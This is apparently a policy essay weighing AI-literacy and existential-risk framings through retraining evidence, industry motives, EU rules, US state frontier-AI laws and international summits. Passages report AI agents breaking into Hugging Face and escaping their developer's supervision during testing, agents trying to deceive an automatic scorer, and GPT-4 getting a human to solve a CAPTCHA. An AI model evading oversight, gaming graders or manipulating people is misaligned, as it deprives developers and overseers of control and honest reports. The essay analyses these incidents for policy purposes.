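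These comparisons also can't detect whether trained workers take jobs that others would have got. If 100 people apply for 50 jobs, a course can help one of them get a job she would otherwise have missed. An evaluation will correctly show that she earns more, but someone else is now unemployed in her place. A programme can therefore look excellent with a few thousand people even if, with several million, it would mostly change which of them got jobs. The risk is smaller where employers have vacancies they can't fill.

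### Who can reach the new jobs

Many of the workers most exposed to AI are fairly well placed to find other work. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) scored 356 occupations on how well their workers could cope with losing their jobs. Of the 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the median. About 6 million may struggle to find new work, according to Gizmodo's *Workers Most at Risk of Being Hit by AI Layoffs Are Well-Positioned*.

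A score above the median, however, only means these workers are better placed than others. A lawyer with savings and many contacts can usually find another job when her firm closes. But if every firm in the city is cutting legal staff at once, her contacts are looking for work too.

Revelio's data show that workers can miss out even where good jobs exist. Better-paid office roles are still growing in the middle-income countries it studied. But of the call centre workers who moved, only 10.8 per cent reached technical support, customer success (helping business clients get value from a product) or software and data, where median pay rose by 7 to 13 per cent. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Workers rarely move into the better-paid roles under present arrangements, but the figures don't show how many had any training, so better courses might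 have helped more of them do so.

Ng described some obstacles to retraining in 2017. A welder might retrain to maintain wind turbines, but the turbines may be in another part of the country. A master welder whose identity depends on other people's respect for his skill may also find it painful to become a novice. Paying people to study, as Ng suggested, would directly address a third obstacle, lack of money.

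Lack of awareness is probably a smaller obstacle than it was. In March 2026, 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 per cent a year earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen* (2026). Only 30 per cent were worried about their own jobs. Some of the others may be in the position Ng described, though no one can yet tell which ones.

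### When AI can do the new job too

Suppose a call centre worker spends a year learning bookkeeping, and by the time she finishes, AI can keep the books. She could start again, but people take months or years to learn an occupation. A new model may acquire the same skills in a single release, and companies can run thousands of copies of it. On this view, the skills argument fails at its first condition, and better teaching can't fix that. Bill Gates warned in August that AI could permanently eliminate jobs, according to IBTimes UK's *Bill Gates Warned of the Next Pandemic* (2026). The writer Martin Ford expects it to disrupt every profession (*AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs*, In These Times). Thorbecke (2026) argues in *What if AI retraining is just a comforting lie?* that if upskilling is to be a bridge to an AI future, "it must lead somewhere".

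Economists are mostly sceptical of mass joblessness, and they have a good reason to doubt that work could disappear completely. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs a secretary, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend operating. Similarly, even if AI were better than people at everything, it would make sense to use it where its advantage was greatest and leave the rest to people, as long as there was not enough computing power to do it all. But we can't infer from this what the remaining work will pay. No employer will pay a person much more than AI would cost to do the same job, and that cost could fall a long way.

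How soon this becomes a problem depends on how fast AI progresses, and Ng and the people he criticises disagree about that too. He thinks human-level AI is decades away. If AI continues to do 30 to 40 per cent of most jobs, many workers can learn to do the rest. If it does 90 per cent, a firm would have to sell ten times as much to keep its staff, and few could.

The counter-reply is that companies and governments can influence which jobs AI takes, because the same technology can replace a worker or help her. For example, a system that answers customers by itself removes a job, but one that finds the right policy document while a person talks to the customer may let a beginner do work that used to need years of experience. The economist Daron Acemoglu argues for developing more systems of the second kind, which he calls "pro-worker", according to IANS, and Mollick wants governments to encourage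 them. The Stanford payroll data offer some support, since jobs for young people have declined mainly in occupations where people tend to use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it more to assist workers.

This doesn't prove that employers had a choice. Some tasks may be easier to automate, in which case a call centre that used AI to assist its staff would have higher costs than rivals that replaced theirs. Employers do have a financial incentive to replace workers. Revelio reports that TP, a global call centre operator, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost-cutting, and that the head of TaskUs, another outsourcing company, has said AI agents could reduce customer support costs by 25 to 50 per cent.

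Governments can change those incentives, or help people whose skills no longer earn a living. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* groups possible policies under "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts", and retraining is only one such policy. Steering works best while a person with AI still does a job better than AI alone. Once the person adds nothing, a rule that keeps her in the job or a direct payment would protect her income, whatever skills she has learned.

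## Whose interests does each framing serve?

Andrew Ng, who urges workers to learn new skills, co-founded a company that sells courses. Dario Amodei warns of catastrophe and runs a company that sells AI. Neither fact shows that either man is wrong. Each side also accuses the other of helping AI companies.

### Warnings as advertising

Serazio argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that extinction warnings can advertise the technology, because a machine powerful enough to wipe out humanity can probably also handle office work such as invoicing. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour adds that insiders who give these warnings are presenting their own work as "maximally important" and worth unprecedented investment.

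Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggests that a company might make its product sound scarier than it is because this is "the best advertising money can't buy". Its example is the system card, a document about the model's training and failures, that OpenAI voluntarily published when it released GPT-4 in 2023. The card included a story about the model getting a human worker to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out robots, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari has since retold. It left out the prompts and interventions with which people had helped the model. The omission could have been marketing, but it could also have been careless summarising.

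In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), Philip Ball accepts that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger gave their warnings in good faith, but thinks alarm can work as salesmanship whatever the speaker intends. Writing in Prospect the next month, he called the result "narrative capture". In his view, Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond most people's comprehension, and they now seem to believe it themselves. The danger then becomes further proof of their genius. Ball is also dismayed that nobody asked how Hubinger had arrived at his figure of more than 10 per cent. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that the figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god."

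Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects to the term "artificial intelligence". In an encyclopedia article, *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), she says it has been a marketing term since it was coined in a grant proposal to make a collection of different problems appeal to a funder. She argues that using one name for chess programs, protein models and chatbots creates the illusion of a single flexible intelligence, when each is a separate system built for a particular purpose. That description fits the leading models of 2026 poorly, since they write software, prove theorems and translate novels without anyone building a new system for each task, but her history of the term doesn't depend on it.

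It is harder to show that the warnings help companies attract investors or customers. Bender reports that global investment in AI reached $252.3 billion in 2024, but she attributes this to the fluency of chatbots, which makes people imagine a mind behind the text. If she is right, companies could have raised the money without mentioning extinction. According to a picture caption in Jacobin, the warnings haven't hurt business, but that would also be true if they had no effect. A proper test would compare the change in a company's orders or share price after a warning with the change at similar companies that gave none. The warnings look like poor advertising among the general public, since most Americans distrust AI executives and many want AI to slow down. Investors and corporate customers may react differently.

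### Rules that suit the largest companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that the rules serve the industry. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and a group of executives that included Amodei, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg signed a set of voluntary safety standards. Two days later, Timnit Gebru said that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture" (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*). Gebru thinks executives market faulty, unreliable products as superintelligent and lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that courts won't hold them liable under existing laws.

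O'Shaughnessy (2023) made an older version of the charge in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, warning that if governments required a licence to train advanced AI, small businesses and open-source developers would struggle to compete. If a licence cost $5 million in tests and legal fees, for example, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05 per cent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half. The large company might welcome the rule even though it would have to pay.

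Rules aimed at future dangers can also fail to cover today's products. In 2023 the White House negotiated voluntary commitments with leading AI developers. According to O'Shaughnessy, these applied only to models more powerful than any then available, as OpenAI and others had lobbied for, and largely freed the companies from responsibility for products they were already selling. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told Congress that his proposal for licences was "not for what these models are capable of today". In the same hearing he dismissed questions about privacy and copyright.

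Strict licensing and self-regulation are opposite policies, so a company that wanted one would usually oppose the other. Critics who accuse the industry of seeking both need to specify which companies want which policy. Still, either policy could help a large developer, since licensing could keep rivals out of the market and self-regulation could let the developer avoid government oversight.

### Blaming the machine

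Ball also argues that people who warn of doom misdirect responsibility. When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, the press widely reported that it had "gone rogue". But the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the usual safeguards against hacking were off and that engineers had inadvertently left the model a route to the internet. OpenAI's staff could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. Ball complains that Amodei wrote about AI agents as if they were a natural phenomenon, like a virus. He also quotes the linguist Brigitte Nerlich, who objected that the investigators described agents as "coordinators" and "recruiters" but never described the corporations as people in charge, with norms and ethics of their own.

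This is a good reason to choose words carefully, but it doesn't make the fear of losing control of AI less reasonable. Describing how an AI system escaped control doesn't excuse the developers who made the escape possible. Most people who fear loss of control want developers to be held responsible for what their systems do, and the carelessness that Mitchell describes is part of what they fear.

### Blaming the user

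A company can also escape blame if people hold its customers responsible. In her encyclopedia article, Bender borrows the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher M. C. Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In a highly automated system, the person closest to an accident, such as the safety driver in a self-driving car, absorbs the blame and so protects the organisation that built the system.

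The understanding-and-skills framing could put ordinary users in the same position. Once a course has told a nurse to check a chatbot's answers, any error she misses looks like her fault. In November 2025, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter that Bender writes with the sociologist Alex Hanna and others, accused OpenAI of trying to make users responsible for its chatbot's bad medical and legal advice, though it agreed that nobody should use a chatbot for such advice. Two months later, another issue had the headline "ChatGPT Wants Your Health Data". A company that asks for people's medical information should expect them to take its answers seriously.

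Bender and Hanna are as hostile to the skills framing as they are to talk of extinction. The notes to a July 2026 episode of their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, dismiss "responsible use" in schools as a story that treats automation as inevitable. In November they complained that leading Democrats were growing closer to the technology industry and "'AI safety' grifters". In *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (2026), Bender objected to the idea that people who oppose AI are frightened or "under-informed". If the public's objections come from ignorance, a company can respond with a course and carry on as before. This commercial use of the deficit model would suit a company even if the course were excellent.

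The charge is most convincing when the developer could fix the fault. A teacher can warn a thousand people about an agent's all-or-nothing "Allow" button, but the developer can change it for everyone. The user is better placed to catch other faults. No developer knows that a patient is allergic to penicillin unless somebody enters it, so the nurse still has to check.

### Learners as consumers

Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, argue that the teaching is biased. They conclude that four frameworks, from the U.S. Department of Labor, Pennsylvania State University, UNESCO (the UN education agency), and the European Commission and OECD, all treat the learner as a consumer who uses AI's answers carefully and responsibly but has no part in deciding how companies build the systems. The frameworks cover how to use AI well. Lund and Teel want learners also to ask how these systems came to frame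 a question in a particular way, and whose interests that serves.

Lund and Teel borrow from the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who criticised teachers for depositing knowledge in passive students as if in a bank. Freire argued that students taught this way learn to adapt to the world instead of changing it. Lund and Teel therefore propose that AI literacy should have three parts: using AI for one's own purposes, questioning the assumptions behind its answers, and taking part in its governance, for example by responding to a public consultation or organising a union. They call someone who does these things an agent, even if that person has modest technical skills, and they consider a brilliant programmer who uses AI only to work faster a consumer.

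Their evidence is weaker than their theory. They describe no method for coding the four frameworks and quote only a few words from them. They concede that the Penn State framework explicitly addresses equity, labour and democracy. For the European and OECD framework, they cite a 2025 World Economic Forum article, but the version presented in June 2026 includes having pupils consider whose interests a system serves. So "consumer" fairly describes the frameworks' emphasis, but it is an exaggeration if it means that they leave out power altogether.

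Lund and Teel also say that the omission reflects the interests of those who write the courses, "typically the same institutions that create AI systems". Their own examples don't fit this claim well, since three of the frameworks come from public bodies and the fourth from a university. Perhaps these bodies have absorbed the industry's view of what people should learn. But a labour department wants people to find work, so it has its own reason to teach practical skills, and a school may avoid lessons on the politics of AI because parents would complain.

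### Who pays for the teaching

AI companies pay for a lot of the effort to teach people about AI. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, one of the two big American teachers' unions, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from three AI companies. Microsoft promised $12.5 million over five years, OpenAI promised $10 million over the same period, including $2 million in technical resources, and Anthropic promised $500,000 for the first year. The academy aimed to train 400,000 teachers in five years, about a tenth of those in the United States.

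That is $57.50 per teacher, which is very cheap if the teachers go on to recommend the companies' products to their pupils. A teacher who learned to plan lessons with ChatGPT may well favour it when her school chooses what to buy. The union wants teachers rather than technology companies to decide how schools use AI, and it may have thought it could have more influence from inside the project. It could gain that influence even if the companies also gain customers.

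Company funding alone doesn't show that the lessons are biased. A company-funded course can teach something useful and true, as Google's flood-prediction game does. A better test of bias is what the course leaves out. A researcher could compare company-funded courses with independent ones and count how often each includes advice against using AI for a task, lawsuits against developers, or instructions for complaining to a regulator. The courses would need to match in subject and pupils' age, since a short game for 12-year-olds will leave out lawsuits whoever pays for it.

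Some programmes are independent of the AI companies, such as the free Scottish course that Duarte's organisation helped to create. Duarte also argues for giving the public more power, which hardly serves the companies' interests. UNESCO's framework doesn't have an AI company behind it as the teachers' academy does, yet Bender and Hanna criticised it in their episode on responsible use. Their objection to this kind of teaching would therefore remain even if no company paid for it.

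OpenAI and Anthropic have warned of catastrophe and have also paid to train teachers. A company can use both framings, telling legislators that its technology is immensely powerful and telling schools that it is safe when trained people use it. So the accusations that each framing serves the industry could both be true, and neither is distinctively the industry's framing.

### How much a motive matters

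A claim can be true even if the speaker profits from it. A roofer who says a roof leaks may want the job, but the homeowner can check by looking at the ceiling. The speaker's motive matters more when listeners can't check the claim and have to rely on the speaker's word, as most people do with AI.

A warning is stronger evidence if the speaker would be unlikely to give it were it false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is extremely dangerous. An executive has a 90 per cent chance of giving a warning if the danger is real and, because warnings make good publicity, a 60 per cent chance if it isn't. His warning should raise the listener's estimate only to about 14 per cent. A researcher with nothing to sell has a 60 per cent chance of giving a warning if the danger is real and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't. Her warning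 should raise the estimate to 40 per cent, although she is less likely than the executive to give one.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that many of the people giving warnings are like the researcher. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. He also lists people who left, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander says Coxon probably gave up millions.

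These cases are difficult to explain as salesmanship, but Alexander claims too much when he says that company staff are no more likely to raise the alarm than other people, because he gives no figure for staff to compare with the survey. He also describes Hinton as unaffiliated with any major AI company, which became true only when Hinton left Google in 2023. People outside the companies can have interests too, though they have less at stake than an executive with shares. An academic may get more funding if her field seems important, and someone who runs a non-profit that works to prevent human extinction needs donors who fear it. Alexander himself helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*, a much-discussed scenario in which AI may destroy humanity.

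Alexander's evidence about Amodei is stronger. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology, Amodei took part in a long discussion of AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he publicly worried about an arms race between developers. So he can't have invented the danger to sell Anthropic's products. But his early concern makes his recent warnings less informative, because someone who has expected danger since 2013 might have found reasons to warn of it in 2026 whatever his company's models did. His warnings can also be sincere and still help Anthropic, and Ball claims only that they help it.

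An insider's account is also more reliable on some subjects than on others. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defends Coxon against personal attacks and accepts that Coxon can say what people at OpenAI and Anthropic are thinking, but argues that some of his other claims are speculation or outside his expertise. Someone who works at a company for three years can learn whether colleagues are frightened, and perhaps whether managers ignore safety tests, but not how to calculate the chance of extinction, which nobody knows how to do.

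Commercial motives can also lead people to play down danger. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for computer science with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, says he isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to Alexander. Anyone who discounts Amodei's word because of his shares should discount LeCun's too.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement that Amodei signed, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the new statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause development unilaterally. The statement had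 more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter.

The theory that talk of existential risk is marketing doesn't easily explain why the organisation best known for warning of extinction attacked one of the companies most associated with such warnings, shortly before that company planned to sell shares to the public. Investors who took the statement seriously would have paid less for the shares.

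The statement is weaker evidence that experts fear extinction. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, and included the psychologist Steven Pinker, a long-standing critic of predictions of AI doom. People who agree on little else can agree that a company doesn't live up to its own warnings, and some may have signed simply because they dislike Anthropic. Anthropic's competitors would also gain if customers believed the statement, but that isn't evidence that they were involved.

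### What would show capture

To show that a framing had changed regulation in the companies' favour, critics would need evidence that:

1. companies used the framing to ask for a particular rule, or for no rule;
2. officials gave them what they wanted because of it, and would otherwise have done something stricter;
3. the companies ended up better off, for example with less liability or fewer competitors.

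Lobbying records can establish the first point, and accounts can help with the third. The second is the hardest to establish because it concerns a law that doesn't exist. Early drafts, officials' emails and minutes of meetings would help, as would a comparison with places where the framing was less common.

The White House commitments of 2023 are the best documented case. OpenAI had asked for rules that covered only future models, and the commitments covered only those. But companies agreed to them voluntarily, and might have made no commitments at all without the alarm about AI. Congress did not enact Altman's licensing scheme, so the burden on small competitors remained hypothetical.

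Other evidence suggests that the existential-risk framing does not serve large AI companies. When California considered a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024, OpenAI opposed it in a letter to the senator who wrote it. The laws that California and New York passed in 2025 apply to the developers of the most powerful models, the same companies that regulatory capture is supposed to protect. A light law can still benefit a large company if it prevents a stricter one. But Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI after holding a panel on existential threats, which Bender and Hanna (2026) mocked in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*. It is hard to see how a pause would help OpenAI.

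The voluntary standards of September 2026 fit Gebru's charge better, since the companies got public credit for safety without a binding obligation. It is less clear whether the standards spared them anything stricter. The White House was unlikely to impose binding rules anyway, because Trump had largely dismissed the warnings and his administration was already fighting state laws on AI. Congress was more likely to do so. If members who had called for urgent action began to cite the standards as a reason to drop their bills, that would be good evidence of capture.

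The equivalent evidence for the understanding-and-skills framing would be a government that chose training instead of a rule. The Department of Labor's framework places no requirements on developers, but this doesn't show that it replaced a law that would have done so. The teachers' academy is a better test. Researchers could compare school districts where many teachers took the training with similar districts where few did, and see which later restricted AI in classrooms, demanded safer products from suppliers, or signed contracts with the three companies that paid for the training.

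## What have governments chosen to do?

Governments have mostly encouraged AI literacy and relied on companies to report catastrophic risks. Few have required anyone to do much about either.

### Europe's literacy duty

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act has required organisations that develop AI systems (providers) or use them at work (deployers) to see to the AI literacy of their staff. A bank that buys a chatbot and the company that built it must therefore both consider training, whether for cashiers or engineers.

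The original wording required organisations to ensure a "sufficient level" of literacy "to their best extent". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this mandatory duty, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. But the European Parliament's amendments of March 2026 kept an explicit obligation on organisations, according to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*.

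The final text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept the duty but weakened it. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

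Suppose an insurance company shows its claims staff a 20-minute video, and one of them later rejects a claim because of made-up information from a chatbot. Under the old wording, an inspector could have asked whether the video gave staff a sufficient understanding of the system, but under the new wording, showing a relevant video may be enough. A video about making pictures wouldn't be enough, because the company still has to take into account what its staff know, how they will use the system and whom it will affect.

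Legislators said that a strict duty would not suit every kind of organisation and that it burdened smaller firms. They referred to data on this burden but gave no figures. They also wrote that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whatever the law requires, but that is a poor reason to require less. A better reason would have been that inspectors had no good way to measure whether people's AI literacy was sufficient. Self-ratings and attendance records are both poor guides to how safely people use AI.

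The amendment also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply. The Commission and national governments must support organisations' efforts, especially those of small firms.

Article 4 covers people who operate AI on an organisation's behalf. It would apply to a detective who runs a face match, but not to someone like Angela Lipps, who was jailed because of one. It therefore does little to inform the public.

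The same legislators took a different approach to software that makes fake nude pictures of real people. From 2 December 2026, nobody may sell an AI system for this purpose, or sell one without adequate safeguards if people could foreseeably use it this way. Users break the ban only if they set out to make such material. The ban places the main responsibility on the developer and none on the women in the pictures. But the Omnibus postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027. Lewis Silkin considers that delay the most consequential change.

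### Skills programmes in America and Britain

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (2025). It set up a task force of senior officials and a national AI competition for students. It required federal agencies to seek partnerships with AI companies, universities and non-profits to produce online lessons for schools. The education secretary was to give AI priority in existing grants for teacher training, and the labor secretary was to promote apprenticeships in AI-related occupations.

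The order names no new sum of money, but it can still take resources from other subjects. Suppose a grant pays for 1,000 teachers to take courses, and officials now reserve 300 of the places for AI. Then 300 fewer teachers learn to teach reading or mathematics, and no budget records this as spending on AI.

Most of the order concerns the economy. It aims for students to become "active and responsible participants in the workforce", where a supporter of civic literacy might have written "citizens", and mentions critical thinking only in passing. The government's web page *AI education* describes the goal as helping America to "maintain global dominance" in the technology. This version of the understanding-and-skills framing addresses the complaint that workers lack skills, but has little to do with over-reliance or holding institutions to account. It assigns work to schools and agencies, but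 places no duty on the companies that develop AI. The Department of Labor followed with a voluntary literacy framework in February 2026.

In June 2025 the British government announced TechFirst, a £187 million scheme for digital and AI skills. One part, costing £24 million, was meant to reach a million school pupils over three years, or £24 per pupil. The government also agreed with large technology companies to train 7.5 million workers by 2030, and later raised the target to 10 million.

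These are targets for how many people the programmes reach. The number of people who finish a course doesn't show whether they check a chatbot's answers afterwards or keep their jobs. Officials could find out by assigning some places at random, as in the trials of training for low-paid workers.

### Three American laws on catastrophic risk

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on catastrophic risk from the most powerful AI models. California was first, when its governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act has no education programme, despite its name. Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026)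 report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

All three laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have done at least one of the following:

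- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This covers both misuse and loss of control, but the threshold is far below extinction. Someone who thinks superintelligence will never exist could still support these laws for fear of an ordinary disaster. The words "single incident" also exclude many harms, such as mass unemployment or a system wrongly refusing benefits to a million people, one at a time.

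The table draws mainly on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but safety framework and audit from January 2028 |
| Large developers publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
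| Developers publish a report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
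| Who pays for administration | The state | Large developers | Large developers |

All three laws centre on a safety framework, in which a large developer must explain how it decides whether a model is dangerous and what it will do about the danger. The state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework but does not set a level of safety that the framework must achieve, so a developer that promises little has few commitments it could be fined for breaking.

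SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its promises later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its commitments to unilaterally pause development in February 2026, a month after the law came into force.

California's SB 53 replaced a much broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the vetoed bill would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk and required developers to install a means of shutting them down. Legislators also narrowed SB 53 before they passed it. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

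A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that only just counts as large, with revenue of $500 million, and 0.002 per cent for one with revenue of $50 billion. A company might well worry more about the publicity than the fine.

### Would Hugging Face have counted?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test of these laws because California's was already in force. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out most of the grounds for a mandatory report. The remaining ground applies if a model used "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

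OpenAI's agents tried to deceive an automatic scorer, but they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Lawyers could argue about whether that meets the definition, so OpenAI may not have had to report the most alarming example yet of AI agents escaping their developer's supervision.

Shorter deadlines wouldn't have helped much either, because a deadline that starts with discovery doesn't make a company look harder for incidents. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72 hours begin when it has good reason to believe that one has occurred. OpenAI took about a week to notice the breach.

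Other parts of the laws fit the case better. Large developers have to assess the risks of models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and send the state a summary about every three months. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so a law that applied only to products on sale would not have covered them.

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an outside audit of developers. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, must be able to see unredacted documents, and can't be paid according to the result. The audit tests whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework, but not whether that framework is good. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of qualified auditors, since ordinary auditors may not understand AI safety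 and safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence.

The public has only a small role in all three states. People can report a critical incident but will rarely know of one. Developers' incident reports are exempt from public records laws, and the states will publish only anonymised summaries once a year. The first is due in 2028 under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Voters may therefore learn of a serious incident many months after it happened, without learning which company was involved.

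The US federal government has relied on voluntary cooperation from AI companies. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets companies voluntarily give officials access to powerful new models up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that a federal centre for AI standards already had voluntary agreements to test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), attributes America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

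### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

International AI summits have shifted away from safety, as their names show. Britain held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea followed with the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, France with the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India with the AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

At Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. The declaration also mentioned bias, privacy and the needs of poorer countries, but its plan of work focused on understanding and reducing the risks of the most advanced models.

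The leaders who met in Seoul treated innovation, inclusion and safety as equal goals. The more important result was a promise by sixteen companies to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep severe risks below limits set in advance. California's legislators later cited the industry's voluntary frameworks as a reason for SB 53, because not every developer was publishing enough. The law turned the voluntary promise into a legal duty in one state to have a framework and follow it, though developers still choose their own limits.

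In the statement from the Paris AI summit, "safe" was one adjective in a list that also included "open", "inclusive" and "ethical". The statement gave more space to access, energy use and the future of work than to safety. About 60 countries signed it, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain thought it offered too little on global governance and national security.

The New Delhi summit had seven themes. One was safe and trusted AI, and another was human capital, which includes training and reskilling. The others were mostly about spreading AI's benefits through science, economic growth and wider access to computing power. Dozens of countries endorsed the summit's declaration, this time including the United States.

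Skills therefore became more prominent as safety became less so, but adoption gained far more prominence than skills did. The choice of hosts may explain part of the change, since a government that sets the agenda will naturally favour its own concerns. India has many people who could benefit from AI and few companies that train the most powerful models. Safety work continued even as it received less attention. The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park grew into the *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 edition appeared the same month as the New Delhi summit.

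### Do governments neglect one for the other?

Budgets are a bad way to judge which problem a government takes more seriously. The California Senate Rules Committee estimated that enforcing SB 53 would cost the state's justice department $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff. (The committee assumed that the department would handle incident reports, but the final law gave that job to the Office of Emergency Services.) New York and Illinois will recover their costs from developers. Britain's lessons for a million pupils cost many times more, but only because teaching that many people is expensive.

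Comparing one legal duty with another is fairer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million European organisations each spend €300 on training because of Article 4, for a total of €300 million. Suppose also that ten American developers each spend $5 million on complying with the state laws, for a total of $50 million. The literacy duty might then cost companies far more in total, although no single firm would notice the expense.

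The laws on catastrophic risk are stricter, however, with deadlines and maximum fines. Article 4 of the AI Act now calls for supporting measures, and the Act's list of fines does not mention it, so any penalty depends on national law.

Britain has funded work on both problems. Besides its £187 million for skills, it put an initial £100 million in 2023 into the task force that became its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The two sums cover different periods but are of the same order of magnitude.

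The European Union also addresses both problems, in a single law, the AI Act. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce very large-scale risks. By contrast, the American federal government has asked little of AI companies in either area. These cases are too few to establish a pattern, but none shows a government giving up work on literacy to protect against catastrophe, the trade-off that the distraction argument might lead one to expect.

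When governments weakened a measure or declined to adopt one, they usually wanted to spare businesses the burden. The European Union gave that reason for relaxing Article 4, and the White House gave a similar one for avoiding regulation. The wish for rapid adoption of AI seems to hinder action on public understanding and existential risk more than the two concerns hinder each other.

The Trump administration comes closest to using education as a substitute for rules. It promoted AI training in schools and at work while opposing state laws that put duties on developers. Critics who suspect regulatory capture could reasonably point to this combination, but the administration opposed AI regulation on principle and would probably have fought those laws even without its education order.

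## Can one policy serve both concerns?

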